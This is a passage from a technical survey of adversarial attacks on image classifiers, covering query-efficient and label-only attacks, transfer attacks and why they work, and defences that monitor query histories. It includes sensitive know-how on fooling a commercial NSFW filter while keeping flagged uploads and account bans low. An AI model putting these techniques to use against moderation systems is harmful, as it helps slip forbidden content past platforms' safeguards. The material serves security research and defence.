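A surrogate can save even more queries. Suya and colleagues gave the attacker four surrogate models and query access to all the scores. They first made adversarial examples on the surrogates, then used *Square Attack* only on the images whose examples failed to transfer. This reduced the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, with a success rate of 100% in both cases. Transfer can therefore also help attackers with query access, and a method that needs no queries may be their most efficient first step.

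Label-only attacks also need fewer queries than they once did. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, developed at the same time as Ilyas and colleagues' method, originally took more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found that untargeted RayS attacks on an ImageNet network needed a median of 328 queries to bring the typical change down to 8/255 (about 0.03).

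Targeted label-only attacks remain much harder. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still described the number of queries that label-only attacks need as "prohibitive", although they reported better efficiency than 13 earlier methods. One difficulty is finding a suitable direction in which to change the image. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare the original image with a photograph of the chosen class. They raise each of the original's values where the photograph's is higher and lower it where the photograph's is lower, always by the same amount. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions led to the chosen label at some distance from the original, compared with 0.5% of directions based on photographs of other classes. Their attack tries rotated, cropped and otherwise altered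 versions of the photograph until one works, then looks for a smaller change that produces the same label.

The attack succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries when it had one photograph of the chosen class, and on 77.4% when it had 30. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 5,000 queries would cost $6 instead of $6,474. But the attack could change each image by up to ε = 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, which is easy to see and four times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed. The results therefore don't prove that a targeted label-only attack at ε = 0.05 takes only a few thousand queries.

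On CIFAR-10, with a much smaller budget of 0.03, the attack succeeded on 81.0% of images within 5,000 queries. Against an adversarially trained target, the rate fell to 5.7%, still more than four times the rate of the next best attack in the comparison.

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) trains a surrogate on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did. For each image, the attack gets the target's labels for 300 inputs, trains a small network on them and makes adversarial examples on that network. If these fail on the target, the attack adds them to the training set with the target's labels, narrows its search region and repeats the process. In untargeted label-only attacks on 100 ImageNet images, it fooled a ResNet-50 every time, using an average of 488 queries. The average change to an image was large, at 0.153.

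Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that their attack will succeed within a fixed number of rounds, assuming the attacker can fool the surrogate in every round, even as the search region shrinks. This assumption can't hold for every target, because no attack can succeed against a model that correctly labels every image within the allowed distance. The guarantee therefore depends on the model and the image, and an attacker can't be sure in advance that it applies.

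The next table puts the main results side by side. All of them are for undefended networks trained on ImageNet.

| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Size of change | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Targeted | Up to 0.05 | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| *Square Attack* | All scores | Untargeted | Up to 0.05 | Median 24 | 99.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | Targeted | Up to 0.05 | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
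| Yuan and colleagues, one photograph | Top label | Targeted | Up to 0.2 | At most 5,000 | 40.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 30 photographs | Top label | Targeted | Up to 0.2 | At most 5,000 | 77.4% |
| Chistyakova and Pautov | Top label | Untargeted | Average 0.153 | Average 488 | 100% |

### Why attacks with more information did worse

A label with its score dominates the label alone in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, so an attacker who sees both should do at least as well as one who sees only the label. But Suya and colleagues found that the available attacks did not follow this pattern.

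They knew of only one published attack designed for partial scores, the one by Ilyas and colleagues. To see whether newer methods could do better, they adapted *Square Attack* to the same setting. They ran both as targeted attacks, with a limit of 100,000 queries and access to only the top label's score. As the number of queries grew, the adapted attack did much better than the one by Ilyas and colleagues. However, SignFlip, which uses only the label, beat the adapted attack over most of the query range.

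Having the score did not make the attacker's task harder. Researchers have worked extensively on attacks that use all the scores and attacks that use only labels, but very little on attacks that use a single score, and methods from one setting do not carry over easily to another. Suya and colleagues think there is considerable room for improvement. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that used every score almost always succeeded. An attack that made good use of a single score should have a success rate between the two.

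The success rate of the best published attack is therefore a lower bound on what attackers can do with a given kind of access. If published attacks become less effective after a service stops showing all its scores, part of the drop may reflect how little work has gone into attacks that use partial scores.

### The cost of queries that a service would flag

A price per query makes sense when the attacker is a paying customer. It is less useful when the target is a filter that looks for forbidden content, because a rejected upload can cost the attacker an account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore separate the queries that the target labels as bad, which they call flagged, from all the others:

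cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each query, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flag. They estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. Facebook, for example, let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

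To count flags, they ran label-only attacks on an ImageNet network and treated the image's original label as the forbidden one. At least half of the queries in every attack would have raised a flag, including 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack. So many queries would be flagged because these attacks locate the boundary between labels by probing both sides of it, and on one side the image still gets the forbidden label.

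Attackers can raise fewer flags by making more queries. Suppose one version of an image passes the filter and another does not, and the attacker wants to locate the point between them where the filter's answer changes, to within a thousandth of the distance. Halving the interval each time takes about ten queries, of which around five raise a flag. Moving in small steps from the version that passes may take as many as 1,000 queries, but only the last one raises a flag. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking when you have only one egg.

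They tested this idea on a commercial NSFW detector, using 200 ImageNet images that another classifier had labelled NSFW. To reach a typical change of 32 brightness levels, the original RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while their version needed 311 queries, 79 of which were flagged. If each flag counts as 1 and every query as 0.001, the totals are about 172 and 79, so their version has less than half the total penalty despite using more queries. Under a policy like Facebook's, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The detector did not penalise flagged queries, so these are estimates for a platform that does.

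The commercial detector was harder to fool than the laboratory networks, and Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding was probably the reason. A service that accepts ordinary 8-bit images cannot receive a change smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004, but many attacks rely on much finer adjustments. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack, for instance, used noise of at most 0.001, which would disappear when the image was saved in 8 bits. An attacker would have to use larger noise against such a service, so the query counts from laboratory networks may not apply.

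Transfer attacks avoid most of these flags because the attacker sends no trial queries. Debenedetti and colleagues call them "perfectly stealthy", but note that they succeed less often. The finished example can still be flagged if it fails to transfer, but that is one flag instead of dozens. The advantage disappears if the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's answers, because some of the training images must be ones the target flags.

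### Defences that watch the query history

A service can also look for signs of an attack across many queries. Query-based attacks usually submit long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Defences that record past queries and compare new ones with them are called stateful detection.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes several stateful detectors. The earliest reduces each image to a short numerical summary and looks for similar summaries from the same account, so an attacker can evade it by using several accounts. Blacklight computes a fingerprint for each small piece of an image and compares the fingerprints with a database of queries from all users. A third method, boundary detection, looks for accounts that submit many inputs whose two most likely labels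 have almost the same probability, regardless of what the images look like. Attackers have evaded some of these detectors by making their queries look less alike.

Detectors that rely on similarity can also mistake ordinary use for an attack. A security camera, for example, may send thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues try to tell the two apart by looking at the target's scores over time. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to follow a pattern. The researchers expect no such dependence between the scores for ordinary camera frames. Their system picks out groups of similar queries, using random choices kept secret from the attacker, then checks the scores within each group for such a pattern.

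In their experiments, it detected all the attacks and raised false alarms in at most 6% of cases, compared with 97% detection and 42% false alarms for an earlier detector. Even 6% may be too high in practice, because attacks are probably rare. If one in 1,000 series of queries came from an attacker, a detector with these rates would raise about 60 false alarms for every real attack it caught. A service could investigate after such an alarm, but would have trouble justifying an automatic ban.

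Stateful detection cannot stop a zero-knowledge attack, because the attacker sends the target a single finished input and there are no earlier queries to compare it with. The owner instead needs a model that resists the altered input or a check that can recognise that input in isolation.

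## Why an example made on one model fools another

An attack without queries works only if a change that the attacker computed on another model also causes the target model to make an error. The definition of an adversarial example gives no reason to expect this. The two networks may have different layers and millions of different parameters, and the attacker chose the change using only one of them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ mainly in the property that the two models are assumed to share.

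### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear account of adversarial examples to explain transfer. They started from two premises. First, most networks respond almost linearly to changes in the input, because designers choose components that make training easy. Second, models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, because a learning algorithm that generalises should learn roughly the same weights from different samples of the data. If both premises hold, the direction of a change matters more than the point it leads to. Any direction that points even partly along the target's gradient will raise the target's loss, and a large enough step in that direction will change its answer.

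A small calculation shows how little the models need to have in common. Take two linear models that score colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values. Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and the attacker may change each value by ε = 0.03. An attacker who knows the target's weights can shift the score by ε·m·n, which here is

3,072 × 0.02 × 0.03 ≈ 1.84.

An attacker who has only a surrogate uses the signs of the surrogate's weights instead. The change to each value pushes the target's score in the intended direction if the two models' signs agree, and just as far in the wrong direction if they don't. If the signs agree for a share p of the values, the net shift is (2p − 1) × 1.84. The last column of the table gives the budget the attacker would need if a shift of 0.5 changed the target's answer.

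| Signs that agree | Shift in the target's score | Budget for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full knowledge) | 1.84 | 0.008 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 0.010 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 0 | No budget is enough |

Noise with random signs shifts the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 × 0.03 × √3,072, or about 0.03. A surrogate that agrees with the target on 60% of signs shifts the score by 11 times that standard deviation. For images with 268,203 values, the size that Inception v3 takes, the ratio would be about 104. In high dimension, even such slight agreement therefore does far more damage than noise, although the attacker may need a larger budget than it would need to fool the surrogate. If the models agree no more often than chance, the attack does not transfer.

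Goodfellow and colleagues found some of the evidence for the linear account by moving a single image along the gradient-sign direction. As they increased ε, the network's scores changed nearly linearly, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets. They also trained an ensemble of twelve networks on MNIST. At ε = 0.25, the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those made on just one of its members.

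The second premise, that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, has weaker support. If it is true, the linear classifier should repeat the networks' mistakes. In an MNIST comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, a shallow linear classifier often did, but they accepted that linearity does not explain every shared error.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the first premise. Many networks divide their input space into a large number of regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the strict version of the premise were true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the experiments they lay in different regions, and the network was significantly less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict version, but the paper acknowledges that a weaker one survives,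 because the argument only needs the gradient to stay reasonably constant between the two images.

### Overlapping regions of error

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines in how many different directions an image can be changed to cause an error. Its premise is that two models are more likely to share such directions if each has many of them.

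Researchers have searched for mutually perpendicular directions that each raise the loss by a required amount. The gradient direction raises it fastest. If every direction must have at least a share α of the gradient's effect, the maximum number of directions is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of input values if that is smaller. For example, if each direction needs about 15% of the gradient's effect, a set of 44 is possible.

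For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions in which changing an image fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time, so the errors fill a continuous region. The changes were large, though, with a Euclidean length of up to 5. Over an image's 784 values, a length of 5 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.18, or 46 of 255 brightness levels.

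The same experiment with two convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, yielded only 15.18 directions on the surrogate, of which 2.24 transferred. Yet 68% of ordinary one-step gradient examples transferred between the networks. Transfer can evidently be common even when models share few of these directions, so the number shared is a poor guide to the success rate.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' boundaries between labels were. When both models were deep networks, an image had to move 1.64 units in the adversarial direction to cross the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary was on average another 0.32 units away. A change about a fifth larger than the one needed to fool the surrogate would therefore, on average, also fool the target. Boundaries were also close in random directions and in directions towards images of another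 class, even when the models were of different types. But when the surrogate was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, the boundaries were much further apart in adversarial directions, probably because of how it handled more than two classes.

These measurements explain why examples transfer between models with close boundaries, but not why separately trained models have close boundaries. The difference between the class averages in the data may be one reason. Tramèr and colleagues took handwritten 3s and 7s and moved every image a fixed distance towards the wrong class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This requires only labelled images, not a surrogate model.

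| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic, which also uses products of pixel values | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

This shift provably fools a classifier with some probability above zero if two conditions hold. The classifier must rely on the difference between class averages in its own internal features, and those features must largely preserve the direction of the shift. The first three models met both conditions. The convolutional network failed the second but still made errors on 24% of the shifted digits, so the conditions are not necessary.

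Two accurate models for the same task can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing them. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear and a quadratic model trained on the 3s and 7s. At first, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the models. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so that the product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use that product, but a linear one cannot, because neither pixel is informative on its own.

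Both models remained accurate and easy to fool, but the examples that fooled one did not transfer to the other. The linear model was vulnerable to ordinary gradient changes, and the quadratic model to changes in the signs of the two pixels. To fool both, the attacker had to combine the two changes. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves the same way, but the result shows that accuracy and vulnerability do not guarantee transfer.

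### Fragile but useful features

Transfer failed in the counterexample because the models relied on different features, and it may usually succeed because models rely on the same ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the label well, even though a tiny change to the input can reverse them. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them as readily as it uses ears or tails, and so will any other classifier trained on similar data.

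Their definitions use two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

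A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The attacker can turn it against the classifier without visibly altering the image.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, for instance a dog, and made a small targeted change that caused a standard network to classify it as a cat. They labelled the changed image "cat" and trained a new network on thousands of such images, which looked mislabelled to people. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

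They chose the wrong labels in two ways. In one dataset, each image got a random label, so its visible content didn't predict the label. In the other, every image in a class got the same wrong label. If all dogs were labelled as cats, for example, a network that relied on visible content would call real dogs cats. The table shows accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version |
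|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks had therefore learned something true about the classes from changes that people can barely see.

Ilyas and colleagues connected this to transfer by training five architectures on the set with fixed wrong labels, which they had made using a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from this set. The account predicts this result, but it is a correlation across only five architectures.

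Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the small changes might also contain faint traces of robust features. He calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment, so that figure probably overstates how much accuracy the fragile features can produce on their own. The version with fixed wrong labels is less open to this objection because its robust features point to the wrong class.

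*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns should count as real features just because they work for one classification task. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should also be able to learn good representations from them alone. This challenges the idea that the patterns are useful in general, but transfer between two classifiers for the same task only requires that both rely on them for that task.

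*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that networks respond to small patterns that normally occur as part of larger, recognisable ones, so an attacker can change the small pattern without changing the larger one. It also reports that networks trained to resist attack make better surrogates than standard ones for both untargeted and targeted attacks.

### Examples built not to transfer

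Some adversarial examples do not fit the feature account at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to find changes that fool one network and no other. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. He then looked for changes that would make the first network f output a chosen wrong label t while the other ten, f₁ to f₁₀, kept the correct label y. In symbols, he minimised

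L(f, x', t) + average of L(fᵢ, x', y).

He tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that the search had not used. At ε = 8/255, ordinary targeted PGD examples fooled the first network 99.6% of the time and produced the same wrong label on the new one 52.1% of the time. With his method, the rates were 98.6% and 0.8%. The 52.1% rate is far above the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found for targeted transfer on ImageNet, but here the two networks had the same architecture and training data, and there were only ten labels.

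Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with his own examples, shifting every label to the next class. The new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly but gave the shifted label to 75.9% of them, because it had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. When the experiment used PGD examples, the network classified 23.7% correctly.

He also showed how a network can acquire weaknesses that are not in the data. His images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% were mislabelled. A simple rule separates the two classes even when an attacker can change every pixel a lot. But when he trained a network until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image.

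Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argued that the result strengthens their account of transfer, because the examples that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful. This seems right. Nakkiran's work is a good objection to the claim that fragile features explain every adversarial example, but it supports the claim that they explain the ones that transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the same distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

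An attacker cannot tell from success on the surrogate which kind of example they have found, because a change that fools the surrogate almost every time may still fail on other models.

### Gradient alignment and simple surrogates

The accounts so far concern what models have in common. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much damage a transferred change should do. They measured transfer by the target's loss on the altered input, and assumed that this loss is roughly linear over the size of the change. For a change of Euclidean length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss then rises by about

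ε · ‖∇ₓL‖ · cos θ.

Here ‖∇ₓL‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The length determines the largest shift any attacker could produce with that budget, and cos θ is the fraction of that shift that the surrogate produces. In the worked example above, where all weights have the same size, cos θ is 2p − 1. A surrogate that agrees on 60% of signs therefore has a cosine of 0.2 and produces a fifth of the full-knowledge shift.

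The formula separates two reasons an attack may transfer. The surrogate may resemble the target, or the target may be so sensitive that even an example made on a poor surrogate fools it. In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues penalised large weights during training, which made a network's gradients smaller and the network harder to fool.

They identified a third factor, which affects the attacker's search. A complex surrogate can have an uneven loss with many local peaks, whose positions depend on the particular images in its training set. The attack may climb a peak that the target does not have. To measure this, Demontis and colleagues used the variance of the surrogate's loss over different training sets,

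V = E[ L² ] − E[ L ]².

A simpler or more strongly regularised surrogate usually has a lower variance and gives examples that transfer better, even if it is no more accurate. (Regularisation is any restraint on training that keeps a model simple.)

Demontis and colleagues report that experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces confirmed the analysis. Their digit experiment was close to a true zero-knowledge attack. They trained the target on 5,900 images of 8s and 9s and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the target for labels.

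Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, using untargeted examples made on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. The one-step gradient-sign method fooled the ResNet-50 itself in 49.2% of cases, and a ten-step version did so in 99.6%. On another network, VGG-16, the one-step method did better, fooling it in 54.6% of cases, compared with 36.5% for the ten-step version. The extra steps may have fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the ResNet-50. Part of the difference may also come from the perturbation's size, because the one-step method changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, while the ten-step method doesn't have to.

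The formula's main weakness is that it relies on the same approximation as Goodfellow and colleagues' account, so it becomes less reliable as the change gets larger or the loss more curved. It is also of little use for predicting a particular attack, because computing cos θ requires the target's gradient, which a zero-knowledge attacker doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient lengths are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm, so an attacker can't look up typical lengths for different kinds of model either.

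### Similar representations

A model's owner can see inside the model and could compare its internal activity with that of possible surrogates. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose doing this with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The owner feeds the same images to two networks and records the activity of their internal units. CKA then compares which images each network treats as similar and gives a score from 0 to 1.

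Cox and Bunzel reason that networks with similar representations probably have overlapping regions of error. Most convolutional networks have CKA scores between 0.32 and 0.57 with each other, so they suggest testing a model with at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 and one that scores below about 0.35. They include the dissimilar surrogate because it may expose weaknesses that the similar one misses. They cite earlier work linking CKA to transfer but report no experiment of their own, so their proposal is a plausible use of the shared-representation account but does not test it.

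### Sixty deepfake detectors

It is hard to tell which shared property matters most, because two models usually differ in several ways at once. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ten-step examples from the ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 in 36.5% of cases but fooled a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, in only 7.5%. The transformer's architecture is less similar to the ResNet-50's than VGG-16's is, but the transformer might also be harder to fool with any surrogate.

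Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, designed an experiment to separate these effects. They trained 60 detectors that classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated, covering every combination of:

- six backbones, of which three were convolutional networks and three were transformers;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition;
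- five training sets, four with one type of manipulation each (such as face swapping) and one with all four.

The researchers used each of 60 detectors in turn as the surrogate, altering 2,000 manipulated images so that the surrogate would classify them as authentic, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors, which gives 3,540 ordered surrogate-target pairs. The success rate includes only images that the target had correctly classified as manipulated before the attack.

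They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks and searches for any change that crosses the surrogate's decision threshold. CW-EOT searches for one that crosses it by a set margin. It also averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, so the change cannot depend on the exact position of each pixel. Both attacks fooled the surrogate itself in more than 99% of cases.

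Mamede and colleagues isolated each property by comparing pairs of models that shared it with otherwise alike pairs that did not. The table gives the average increase in the success rate, in percentage points.

| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family, but not backbone | 3.73 | 7.12 |

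All eight differences were statistically significant. A shared backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for CW-EOT. A surrogate's usefulness for a given target therefore depends partly on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives two detectors similar sensitivities close to each image, while shared data lead them to learn similar fragile cues. This would fit both the gradient and the feature accounts, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not measure gradients or representations.

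Pretraining is particularly useful to a zero-knowledge attacker because many developers start from the same few public networks, and further training on a new task apparently leaves some of the original weaknesses in place. The attacker can exploit these weaknesses without any of the target's data.

On average over all pairs, AutoAttack succeeded in only 7.21% of cases and CW-EOT in 19.52%. Mamede and colleagues then calculated a worst case, which they call an oracle. For each image, it counts a success if any eligible surrogate produced an example that fooled the target. When every other detector was eligible and both attacks were allowed, the average rate was 96.37%. The rate was still 64.48% when they excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or had trained on its complete set of manipulated images.

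The 64% figure is an upper bound for this collection of detectors. The strict version leaves 30 to 40 eligible surrogates for each target, so two attacks produce 60 to 80 candidates for every image. Choosing the one that works requires the target's outputs. An attacker without them would have to submit every candidate, so 64% is the success rate per batch, not per example. The strict version also allows shared pretraining, the property that helped CW-EOT most.

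The detectors ranked a manipulated image above an authentic one 93.1% of the time on average when tested on the type of manipulation they had trained on. This fell to 62.6% when all types were mixed and the authentic images came from another source, where guessing would give 50%. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once and tested no defences, so the exact percentages may not apply to stronger detectors. The gap between the average and the worst case still matters to a model's owner, because a target that resists one surrogate may be easy to fool with another.

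### From average transfer to a particular target

Shared data, pretraining and architecture make transfer more likely on average, probably because they lead models to rely on similar features and so to have similar gradients. But these findings are tendencies across many models and images, so an attacker can't tell from them alone whether a particular example will fool a particular target.

For two linear models, the answer is exact. If all n weights have size m, the example transfers when

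(2p − 1) · ε · m · n > d,

where d is the shift needed to change the target's answer. The attacker chooses ε and knows n, but p, m and d all depend on the target. For a curved model, the gradients would also have to stay aligned along the whole path from the original image to the altered one.

The attacker can first test the example on other models. If it fools ten networks of different designs, it probably exploits something they share, and the target may share it too. But this is evidence about the target only if the target resembles those networks. On Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, an example could fool any number of linear models and still fail on the quadratic one.

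To guarantee that an example fools the target, an attacker would need to know a class of models that includes the target and find an example that fools every model in that class. No such example exists if even one model in the class labels the image correctly after every allowed change.

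## Attacks built on publicly available models

An attacker who cannot query the target can download a pretrained image classifier, compute adversarial examples on it and hope that they transfer. The main obstacle is overfitting, in which the attack exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate instead of a weakness that other models share.

Liu and colleagues changed a photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions and recorded the label that each of five ImageNet networks gave to each version. The networks' boundaries lay close together, and all five generally labelled the photograph correctly when the changes were small. The exception was a small hole inside VGG-16's correct region, where it got the image wrong and the other networks did not. An attack that uses VGG-16 as its surrogate and stops in this hole fools it with a very small change but will fail on the other networks.

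An adversarial image can overfit to the surrogate model used to make it, much as a model can fit its training examples too closely and do badly on new ones. The attacker adjusts the image instead of the parameters, and the surrogate takes the place of the training data. Many of the remedies, such as averaging over several models or over varied copies of an image, resemble those used in training.

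Wang and colleagues tested these remedies under a single protocol in their February 2026 benchmark. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 (about 0.06) and, unless stated otherwise, a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks took ten steps. An attack counted as successful if the target mislabeled the image, so the success rates include images that the target would have misclassified anyway.

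Their published averages include the surrogate, a ResNet-50, and five defended targets. The averages below cover only the seven other undefended networks, three convolutional (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The ordinary ten-step gradient-sign attack almost always fooled the ResNet-50 but fooled these seven only 19.6% of the time on average.

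### Smoother gradients

One remedy is to make each step depend less on the surrogate's gradient at a single point. Momentum, which Ilyas and colleagues also used with their estimated gradients, does this by adding each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, and xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ).

Here μ controls how much of the earlier total remains. Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, puts all gradients on the same scale. Momentum raised the average success rate from 19.6% to 34.3%.

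The attacker can also average gradients over points close to the current image. Variance tuning does this with random nearby points, in addition to momentum, and reached 54.6%. Another method, MIG, averages over darker versions of the image. It uses integrated gradients, a technique for estimating how much each pixel contributes to a model's output f:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/s) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at b + (k/s)(x − b) for k = 1, …, s.

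The baseline b is usually a black image, so the sum covers s brightness levels between black and the full picture. MIG averaged 48.4%.

A third approach looks for an image whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss. Reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP, expresses this as a maximisation with a minimisation inside it:

maximise over x' the value of min over n of L(θ, x' + n, y), with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ.

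RAP's inner optimization finds the small extra change n that most weakens the attack, and its outer optimization looks for an x' that works despite n. This is meant to avoid narrow peaks in the surrogate's loss, which the target may not share. RAP averaged 58.4%, and MEF, a later method that also looks for flat regions, reached 86.7%.

Wang and colleagues found that several attacks published after variance tuning performed worse than it did in their tests. One of them, AI-FGTM, averaged 31.5%, below even plain momentum. They attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers, where a new method can look like progress because the strongest earlier methods were left out.

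### Random transformations of the input

The attacker can also transform the image before computing the gradient. If T₁ to T_N are random transformations, each step uses

ḡ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, Tᵢ(x), y).

Like the CW-EOT attack on deepfake detectors, this method discourages changes that depend on the exact position of each pixel. Suya and colleagues compare it to data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of the training images so that it generalises better. The method also resembles attacking several models at once, because a network given a resized image behaves like a slightly different network.

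The earliest method of this kind in the benchmark, DIM, randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. Combined with momentum, it averaged 50.9%. Block shuffle and rotation, which cuts the image into blocks, then moves and turns them, averaged 84.5%. L2T, which learns which combination of transformations to use at each step, averaged 85.5%.

OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations, had the highest average success rate of any untargeted attack in the benchmark, at 96.5%. It fooled ViT, the hardest of the seven networks to fool, in 90.6% of cases, compared with 14.5% for momentum alone.

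The choice of transformation matters, however. TIM, which makes the change less sensitive to small shifts of the image, averaged 31.1%, slightly less than momentum without a transformation. It did better than momentum on some of the defended targets, which suggests that the best transformation depends on the target.

### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an example that fools several models is more likely to fool another. For a targeted attack on k surrogates, they minimised

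−log( Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(y'|x') ) + λ · d(x, x'),

where pᵢ(y'|x') is the probability that surrogate i gives the chosen label, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the size of the change. In practice they set λ to 0 and controlled the size through the step length.

They tested this on the five networks from their single-surrogate experiments, making examples on four at a time and trying them on the fifth. The table gives success rates for 100 images. The ranges show the results when each of the other four networks was used alone.

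| Target | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61% to 81% | 100% | 1% to 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62% to 87% | 99% | 1% to 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66% to 83% | 98% | 0% to 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79% to 81% | 94% | 1% to 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82% to 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

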